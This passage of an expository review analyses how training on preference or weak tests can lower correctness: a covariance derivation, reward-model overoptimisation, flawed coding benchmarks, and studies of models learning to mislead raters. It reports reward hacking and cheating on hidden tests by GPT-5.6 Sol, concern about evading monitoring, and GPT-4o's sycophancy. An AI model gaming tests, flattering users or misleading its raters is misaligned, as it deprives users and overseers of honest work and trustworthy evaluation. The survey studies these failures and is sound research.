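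Other researchers use human critiques as a reference instead of asking people to rate new ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explores comparing a model's critique with the main points of a human one to check whether the model identified the real issue. *EnGRICH* (2026) learns what a good critique should cover from a small set of human examples, then applies what it learned to a larger set that has only preference labels. Both respond to the objection that human annotation of critiques is expensive and hard to scale, which Xie and colleagues and Yu and colleagues also raise against critics like CriticGPT.

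### Why rate the critique at all

Many tasks have no automatic check. No unit test can determine whether an objection to a philosophical argument is good, so *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) uses objections rated by hand and acknowledges that some subjectivity remains. McAleese and colleagues chose code partly because it is easier to evaluate, but they wanted a method for open-ended tasks with no verifiable reward.

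Saunders and colleagues argue that people can often check a critique even when they could not have judged the answer without it. If nobody knows about a kind of security hole, raters will label programs that contain it as safe, and a model trained on those labels will learn the mistake. A critic that points to the hole gives raters a specific claim to test. But a critique does not always make judging easier. A rater checking a critique of a plan for solving climate change, for instance, may have to answer economic questions as hard as the original question.

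Ratings also reward only what the critic writes. On summaries, Saunders and colleagues found that their model was better at detecting that an answer was flawed than at naming the flaw, and the gap remained in larger models. With planted bugs, critics could name flaws that a detection model missed. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to detect edited programs, and critics still named the bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong.

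When a critique is meant for a person, that person has to understand it and be able to tell whether it is true. A reward based on the revision guarantees neither, whereas raters can mark down a critique that is unclear or false. But raters agree only moderately, about 75% of the time when Saunders and colleagues had them compare critiques, and they may favor a false critique if it is persuasive.

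Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured that last risk at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters used an AI fact-checker to help judge the accuracy of 280 sentences written by a language model, all ones where the fact-checker was least confident. When the fact-checker was right, showing its reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy from 71% to 86%. When it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than without help, so the overall gain was not significant. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy less when the fact-checker was right, to 79%, but did no harm when it was wrong.

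A critique is more like reasoning with a verdict than evidence alone. Favouring critiques that include something the reader can test could reduce the risk of misleading them. A reader can confirm "For the list 5, 5, 3 this returns 5" in seconds, but has to take "this function handles edge cases poorly" on trust.

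## Why raising preference can lower task success

Raters usually prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, so we might expect a model trained for preference to become more accurate too. Often it will. The argument that it can also become less accurate has three premises:

1. Preference and task success are correlated but not identical, so some wrong answers score higher than some correct ones.
2. Training on preference changes which answers are common. High-scoring answers multiply and low-scoring ones disappear.
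3. The correlation between preference and success depends on which answers are common.

If all three premises hold, the correlation between preference and accuracy can be positive before training and turn negative during it, after which further gains in preference lower accuracy. Frick and colleagues' 2024 tests give some evidence for the first premise, since even the best reward model they tested picked the wrong answer in 31% of pairs. The other two premises follow from the KL-penalised objective.

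### The covariance of preference and success

For a single prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting checkpoint writes answer y, r(y) the answer's preference score, and s(y) its success, 1 or 0. In this notation, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective is

p_λ(y) = p₀(y) · exp( λ·r(y) ) / Z(λ)

Here λ is 1/β, so a weaker KL penalty means a larger λ, and λ = 0 gives the starting checkpoint. Z(λ) is the sum of p₀(y) · exp( λ·r(y) ) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof that no other policy does as well on this objective.

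Differentiating with respect to λ shows how each answer's probability changes as optimisation gets stronger:

dp_λ(y)/dλ = p_λ(y) · ( r(y) − E_λ[r] )

An answer becomes more common if it scores above the policy's current average, and less common if it scores below. Multiplying both sides by s(y) and adding up over all answers gives the change in expected success:

dE_λ[s]/dλ = E_λ[r·s] − E_λ[r] · E_λ[s] = Cov_λ(r, s)

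The right-hand side is the covariance of preference and success. It is positive when correct answers have higher preference scores on average than wrong ones, and negative when they have lower scores. The subscript λ means these averages are taken over the policy's current answers, not those it wrote before training.

Replacing s with r gives the change in expected preference, which is the variance of r. A variance is never negative, so expected preference never falls. A developer who watches only the reward will see it rise or hold steady, whether success rises or falls.

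With many prompts, the change in success is the average of the covariances between reward and correctness within each prompt. Suppose a reward model gives the same high score to every answer on easy prompts and the same low score to every answer on hard ones. Its scores would correlate with correctness across a benchmark, but training on them would not make the model's answers more likely to be correct.

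### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose the starting checkpoint writes four kinds of answer to a prompt.

| Answer | Starting share | Preference score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct and terse | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong and persuasive | 0.1 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong and careless | 0.3 | −1 | 0 |

The formula gives the policy's answers at any strength of optimisation.

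| λ | Correct, clear (%) | Correct, terse (%) | Wrong, persuasive (%) | Wrong, careless (%) | Mean preference score | Success | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 28 | 34 | 18 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 25 | 28 | 12 | 1.43 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 37 | 10 | 50 | 3 | 2.22 | 0.47 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 21 | 1 | 78 | <1 | 2.76 | 0.22 | −0.18 |

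At first, correct answers score 0.67 on average and wrong ones score 0, so a little optimisation raises success, mostly by removing careless answers. By λ = 0.25, nearly half of the remaining wrong answers are persuasive, and correct and wrong answers both score about 0.90 on average. The covariance is therefore almost exactly zero, and success peaks.

Past that point, wrong answers score higher on average than correct ones. The clear correct answer keeps gaining probability for a while, but mainly from the terse correct one, and the persuasive wrong answer gains faster. As λ grows further, the mean preference score approaches 3 and success approaches zero.

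Checking this score before training would reveal little wrong with it. Given one correct and one wrong answer from the starting checkpoint, the score ranks the correct one higher 75% of the time, more often than the best reward model in Frick and colleagues' tests. For answers from the policy at λ = 1, that rate is only 5%, because the policy now writes different wrong answers while the scoring function stays the same.

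Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers, without any training, has a similar effect. In the example, the chosen answer is correct unless at least one of the n answers is persuasive but wrong, or all of them are careless, so the success rate is 0.9ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ. It rises from 60% with one answer to 72% with two, then falls to 70% with three and 43% with eight.

The outputs could also be critiques, where r is the raters' opinion of a critique and s is the correctness of the revised answer. A courteous code review that misses the bug would then correspond to the persuasive wrong answer.

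In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a closely related formula for the total change since the start of training and apply it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They also show that the direction of change can reverse as optimisation gets stronger, because rare answers with very high scores come to dominate.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction with factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong guess or challenge. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, openly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. When the researchers then sampled ordinary answers and picked the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The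 score gap predicted the direction of the change even though they had measured it on a different model's answers.

### Rewarding success alone

If the reward is s instead of r, training multiplies the weight of every correct answer by e^λ and leaves the weight of every wrong answer unchanged, so success can only rise. At λ = 2 it reaches 0.92, with 31% of answers correct and clear and 61% correct and terse. The ratio of clear to terse correct answers stays at one to two because the weights of both grow by the same factor. The reward doesn't depend on clarity, so it can't teach the model to be clear.

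The mean preference score still rises, from 0.40 to 0.61, because wrong answers scored lower on average. Even stronger optimisation can't raise it above 0.67, the average score of the correct answers at the start.

The two wrong answers also keep their ratio to each other, so the average preference score among right answers and among wrong answers never changes. The sign of the covariance therefore stays the same. On any one prompt, a yes-or-no success reward can raise preference or lower it, but it can't first raise it and then lower it. A graded preference score can first raise success and then lower it because it also changes the mix of answers within each group.

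The constant ratio depends on the KL penalty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows that without this penalty, every way of dividing probability among the correct answers is equally good, including always giving the same one. Even with the penalty, real training may not reach the exact solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments that trained very simple language models with a KL term, starting from eight different random models. Nearly all outputs became valid, but their variety collapsed.

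*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) proposes distinguishing this collapse from ordinary learning by measuring the effective number of distinct solutions among successful outputs only. Moving probability from failures to successes then doesn't count as a loss of variety. In the example, this number starts at about 1.9 and stays there under the exact solution. It would fall to 1 if training happened to keep only the terse answer, even though the success rate would be just as high.

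### When preference and success rise together

Success never falls if every correct answer to a prompt scores at least as high as every wrong one. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the persuasive wrong answer scored 1.5 instead of 3, it would still outscore the terse correct answer, but success would rise to 0.77 at λ = 1 and 0.85 at λ = 2. Strong optimisation leaves only the highest-scoring answer, so success eventually depends on whether that answer is correct.

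A very noisy score can also be safe to optimise. Suppose correctness adds a fixed amount a to the score, and everything else that affects the score has the same distribution among correct and wrong answers. The noise then cancels out, and optimisation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(λa). With a = 1 and λ = 2, success goes from 0.60 to 0.92, just as it does when success itself is the reward. In the four-answer example, the noise doesn't cancel out because an answer's appeal is related to whether it is right, and the most appealing answer is wrong.

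*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for a true utility with no upper limit. It treats the reward as the true utility plus an error. If the error is independent of the utility and both are light-tailed (extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast), weakening the KL penalty can raise the true utility without limit.

If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous average reward by very rarely producing an answer with an extreme error. This barely changes the policy's distribution, so the KL penalty is close to zero, and the true utility need not improve. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. They also say that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. It fails in the four-answer example too, where heavy tails do not cause the decline because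 the scores range only from −1 to 3.

### What the KL penalty does

In the example, the policy would stop at the peak with β set to 4 and go well past it with β set to 1. The developer can't find the peak from the preference scores, so they have to measure task success during training.

The KL penalty does not depend on whether a change improves the policy. Optimising preference with λ = 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 0.26 from the starting checkpoint and a success rate of 0.60. Optimising success with λ = 2 gives the same divergence but a success rate of 0.92. A limit on KL would therefore allow both policies or exclude both.

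*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that keeping a policy close to its starting checkpoint limits how much more often it exploits a faulty reward. The rate of exploitation will be low only if it was already low in the starting checkpoint.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared training runs with KL penalties of different strengths. At a given distance from the starting checkpoint, the penalty made no measurable difference to answer quality. Its effect was similar to stopping training earlier, although they warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

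### Reward model overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues studied how far a developer can optimise a policy against a reward model before quality declines. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against the proxies.

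As optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n:  R = d · (a − b·d)
reinforcement learning:  R = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results with n up to 60,000.

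Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores and a smaller decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to a shift towards answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They point out that independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because with such noise alone the gold score would always rise with the proxy score.

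The covariance result describes this pattern if s is the gold score and r is the proxy score. But the gold model represents preference, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The curves therefore show a learned score diverging from the preferences it imitates. This failure differs from the one in the four-answer example, because a perfect proxy would have removed the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, while in the example success falls even if r is exactly what raters prefer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

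*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for these curves in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's choices between answers in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data allows a policy to move. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score grew roughly in proportion to

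√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting checkpoint brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. More data then helps only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the attainable gain by about 41%. The formula concerns how well the comparisons reveal the gold score, so it gives no reason to expect that more of them would bring preference closer to correctness.

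### When the tests are wrong

The covariance derivation doesn't require r to be a preference score. For example, r could be the result of a set of unit tests, and s could be whether the program does what the user asked for. As λ grows, the policy passes the tests more often, and its success rate approaches the share of correct programs among the initial policy's programs that passed.

Suppose the four answers are programs and the tests miss the fault in the persuasive but wrong one. Three of the four then pass, and the success rate approaches 0.6/0.7, or 86%. If the tests also reject the terse correct program, perhaps because it uses a different function name, the success rate approaches only 0.2/0.3, or 67%. In both cases, the measured pass rate approaches 100%.

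OpenAI found both kinds of flaw in widely used coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each with tests from the change that originally solved it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

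In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct program doesn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

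These percentages come from problems that were hard to solve, so they don't apply to the whole benchmark. The confirmed flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the project's release notes. Passing such a test is better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

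OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a review by software engineers found 249. Some tests also let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%.

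The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some of those passes may be real solutions, but others may be incomplete fixes or lucky guesses about unstated requirements.

Both audits examined tests used to evaluate models, and a developer may choose better tests for training. But repositories are an obvious source of tests for RLVR and for critics trained with CTRL's reward. If a developer uses such tests, a critic could be rewarded for advice that satisfies a faulty test, such as naming a function that the task description doesn't mention. It could also be rewarded for leading the task model to an incomplete fix that still passes the tests.

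Tests that work as intended can still leave out much of what people mean by success. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI systems. On average, the share of changes they would accept was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. This gap is adjusted for the maintainers' also rejecting about a third of the human-written changes, which the projects had originally accepted.

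Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others had poor style, which is more like the difference between the clear correct answers and the terse ones. METR adds that the AI systems had no chance to revise their code after feedback, and that newer models might do better.

### Cheating on difficult tasks

The share of honest solutions among passing attempts also depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a policy passes by cheating in 1% of its attempts at every task. On an easy task that it solves honestly half the time, about 98% of its passes are honest. On a hard task that it solves honestly once in a thousand attempts, only about 9% are. Training on the test result would then mostly reinforce honest solutions on the easy task and cheating on the hard one.

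In June, METR (2026) reported how much cheating could affect its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

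| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on a scoring decision, and METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Every attempt at several of the long tasks involved detected cheating, so leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for those tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

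This was an evaluation, so it can't show what training on such scores would do. But a developer who rewarded the same model for every pass would use the scoring in the last row, and on tasks where every attempt involved cheating, any reward would go to an attempt that cheated.

Counting detected cheating as failure improves the reward, but it also makes the detector part of the reward. A policy can then increase its reward by solving tasks honestly or by cheating in ways the detector misses. METR raises a similar concern about GPT-5.6 Sol's successors. If they show much less misconduct, METR would want to know whether they have stopped misbehaving or learned to evade the monitoring.

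## Evidence on whether approval and correctness separate

The covariance result explains how training for preference can lower success, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers have to measure approval and correctness on the same outputs, ideally before and after training. Few have done this with human raters, and the best-known attempt is disputed.

### Three training runs

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models in three settings and had people judge their outputs before and after training. They distinguished three rewards. The true reward is whether an output is correct. The human reward is whether a rater with limited time believes it is correct. The training reward is an automatic proxy for the human reward. They predicted that training on the proxy would increase raters' approval more than correctness.

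Two of the settings used QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. They ran a short round of SFT on Llama-2-7B with 531 examples, then PPO against one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model imitated people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

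The third setting used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. The policy was DeepSeek-Coder-7B after SFT on reference solutions. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how raters work. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, meaning those that the initial policy's programs passed most often, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated at 0.59 with raters' judgments, compared with 0.63 between raters and 0.49 between raters and the full set of tests.

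The "preference" reward for programming is a verifiable reward with a very weak test suite, and training used no human preferences. The run shows what can happen when code is checked as superficially as a hurried rater might check it. A reward model fitted to people's choices might behave differently.

Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to judge each argument and could see the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which model had written each answer. For each task, Wen and colleagues chose 250 questions, 200 from those on which the initial and trained policies were both right or both wrong and 50 from those on which only one was right. They then reweighted the results to represent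 the whole dataset.

| Setting | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate (%) | Wrong outputs approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong more than half the time, although some of those errors were "unsure" answers, which Wen and colleagues counted as rejections.

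The false positive rate in the last column is stronger evidence than the change in approval. If we treat the ratings before and after training as independent, a difference between two approval rates on 250 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain of 6.0 points could be chance. The false positive rates cover only questions that both policies got wrong, probably about 100 in each setting. Their difference has a standard error of about 7 points, and they rose by 18 to 24 points. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of raters made more errors on the trained policy's outputs, so the rise didn't come from only a few of them.

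The trained policies were better at making wrong answers look correct. On reading questions, the initial policy's arguments sometimes switched from one option to the other, while the trained policy's arguments stayed consistent and were supported with invented statistics or selective quotation. On programming problems, the initial policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained policy's could pass all three to five. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the initial policy's program on the same problem. The trained policy also wrote fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, which made raters rely on their tests instead of reading the code. Raters spent slightly longer on its programs, 558 seconds against 540, but made more mistakes in judging them.

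Training for approval had done little to improve correctness. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues instead trained the policies on correctness itself, then had people judge outputs for 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the stand-in rewards. On reading questions, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not encourage good arguments, and raters chose "unsure" because the explanations were unconvincing. When judging programs, raters became more confident and better calibrated.

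### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the ICLR blog track, that bugs in the training code may explain much of this. When they reran the experiment with the general reward model, the reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The SFT checkpoint that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

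Chandna and colleagues then found that much of the text was missing:

- In both reading settings, the reward model saw the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story.
- The policy saw only the beginning of each story, cut to about a tenth of its usual length. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the short and full versions, it judged 86–88% of the short ones insufficient to determine the answer.
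- In programming, the code cut off roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read.

If the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can improve little except how convincing the answers sound. The covariance between reward and correctness will then be close to zero, even if raters with access to the story would strongly prefer correct answers. Chandna and colleagues consider the missing story text a major bug by the standards of production RLHF and note that the paper never mentions it.

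They corrected one experiment, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can handle much longer inputs, and had the policy give its reasoning before its answer. During PPO, accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

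To see how much of this came from the story, Chandna and colleagues removed the text again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the gain. Because accuracy didn't fall either, they conclude that reward hacking had disappeared even without the story. They define reward hacking as a rise in the training reward together with a fall in correctness. Wen and colleagues made a weaker claim, that approval rises without a matching gain in correctness. A run in which the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance still fits that claim.

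The corrected experiment also changed the reward. The reward model is now prompted to determine whether the policy's answer is correct, and the prompt labels each quotation as an exact match to the story or not. This is closer to an informed check of correctness than to an ordinary user's vote, and it may account for part of the 23-point gain. The result is good evidence that a well-informed learned reward can raise correctness, but weaker evidence about preference data from people who don't check answers.

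Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether raters would approve more of the corrected policy's wrong answers. They argue that a policy would have to exploit the reward model before it could learn to mislead people. They also did not rerun the programming setting or the task-specific setting, though they expect the same problems in the latter. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and they had a small academic budget. They would be somewhat surprised if the shortened inputs and outputs explained most of the effect in programming.

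They agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that these experiments show how strong the effect is in standard RLHF, which uses feedback from annotators.

### The reply, and what still stands

The original authors have replied that the reward models' limitations were part of the design. They argue that people with little time can't check a long article against every answer, so a reward model without access to the article imitates realistic supervision. They add that they never prompted a model to deceive, fine-tuned one on deception or explicitly rewarded deception, and that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. They stand by the claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts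 as unintended.

The reply is reasonable about intent but less convincing about realism. Wen and colleagues gave their raters the passage and three minutes to consult it, which is enough time to look up a quotation. The reward model could not look up quotations, so it had less information than the people it stood in for. A developer who wants correct answers would also normally give the policy the text it has to answer questions about.

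The human measurements still stand. People approved far more of the trained policies' wrong outputs, and Chandna and colleagues neither repeated nor challenged those judgments. The reading results show that a policy can learn to persuade people when the reward can't detect errors. They no longer support the broader claim that standard RLHF does this, and the one corrected run is evidence against it.

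The programming result is less weakened, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and raters could run the code. But the reward was based on two easy tests, so the result shows that training on a weak check can produce programs that also pass when people check them in a similar way.

The appendix result still holds, and it complicates the criticism a little, because Wen and colleagues' policy became more accurate when they rewarded correctness. If they used the same shortened stories there, the policy could improve despite the missing text, perhaps by learning which options tend to be right. Withholding the full story from the reward model may then have done more damage than withholding it from the policy.

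### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case from a deployed system involves users' ratings. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

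OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025. The company wrote that it trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

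For example, suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a tenth of the main signal's weight, the frank answer has the higher total, 1.02 to 0.69. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.2. Training then favours the flattering answer, although neither signal has become less accurate.

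The warning signs before release were the impressions of some expert testers, who thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

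Users' approval rose while the model moved away from OpenAI's own standard for how it should behave. This is weaker evidence about correctness, because OpenAI's offline evaluations include math and coding and it reported no drop in either. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removes only the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. The case does show that approval from real users can't replace a test for the specific fault a developer is worried about, because the sycophancy was part of what users liked.

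### Programmers' choices and programmers' speed

Researchers can measure how helpful a model is to programmers by timing their work instead of asking for their opinions. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked alone, and the others used one of seven models, which either completed code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers checked solutions with private unit tests and measured preference by how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat.

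People working alone took about 400 seconds per task. People with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, compared with 64 less for CodeLlama-34b and 60 less for GPT-4o. People with the smaller CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds more. No model significantly changed the number of tasks people finished.

Programmers accepted 15% of GPT-3.5's suggestions, 9% of CodeLlama-7b's and 5% of CodeLlama-34b's. They accepted CodeLlama-34b's suggestions less often than CodeLlama-7b's, even though CodeLlama-34b appeared to save a minute per task and CodeLlama-7b saved no time. Programmers complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored the context, and its chat version took about 10 seconds to respond, twice as long as the others.

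Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance, which is a strong conclusion to draw from these data. Only one model ranks differently on preference than on performance, and neither its lower acceptance rate relative to CodeLlama-7b (p = 0.19) nor the time it saved compared with no assistance (p = 0.12) is statistically significant. The comparison between chat and autocomplete is more persuasive because programmers rated chat models as significantly more helpful but performed about equally well with either.

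The rate at which programmers kept accepted suggestions agreed better with their speed. The researchers checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the program 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Programmers kept those from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. Keeping a suggestion is a more considered judgment than accepting it, because a programmer may accept one just to read it properly.

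Scores on coding benchmarks also tracked productivity, but with diminishing returns. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on the HumanEval benchmark than the chat version of CodeLlama-7b, and people worked 22.8% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only 8.3% faster with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The models are old and the tasks were short, so the exact relationship may no longer hold. Nobody in the study trained a model on acceptance rates, so the results show a risk in using them as a reward, but not what training on them would do.

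When human approval and unit test results differ, the raters aren't necessarily wrong, because tests can miss some of the code's value. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked 49 experienced programmers to rate generated code. Code that passed its tests usually got high ratings, but programmers also valued code that failed if it reduced the work left to do. For example, a function with one wrong index may fail its tests and still save a programmer time. A score that combined test results with similarity to a reference solution had a 14% stronger correlation with the ratings than test results alone.

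### Votes on math, citations and medicine

Newer studies compare preference with other judgments of the same outputs, and some find considerable agreement. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examined people's votes between two answers to math-related prompts, using a language model to judge correctness. Preference and correctness correlated at 0.71. When exactly one answer was correct, people chose it 74% of the time. This is somewhat higher than the 69% for the best reward model in Preference Proxy Evaluations, though the questions were different.

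A reward model fitted to such votes would tend to favour correct answers on average. But people tended to choose wrongly when a problem involved complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discount rates, taxes or square roots, so preference could favour the wrong answer on these prompts.

In 23% of the pairs, one answer was correct and the other was incorrect. Both were correct in 67% and both were wrong in about 10%. In more than three quarters of the votes, people therefore had to choose on something other than correctness, such as the style of explanation. A reward model trained on all the votes would learn a lot about style.

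People also notice some objective faults without special effort. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges were less likely to choose an answer to a research question if its inline citations didn't match its reference list, which can be a sign of invented sources. This fault is easier to find than an error in a tax calculation, because the reader only has to compare two parts of the same answer instead of redoing the calculation.

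Approval and correctness can separate even when the raters are experts, at least in medicine. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between two answers and rated both on several aspects of safety. Depending on the aspect, the chosen answer was rated no safer than the rejected one in 39% to 46% of votes. In 19.8% of votes, it was rated no safer on any aspect. These figures overstate how often preference and safety conflict because they include ties, where a clinician has to choose on other grounds. But they mean that a reward model trained only on the votes would miss safety judgments that the same clinicians could have provided directly.

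### Preferred plans and helpful plans

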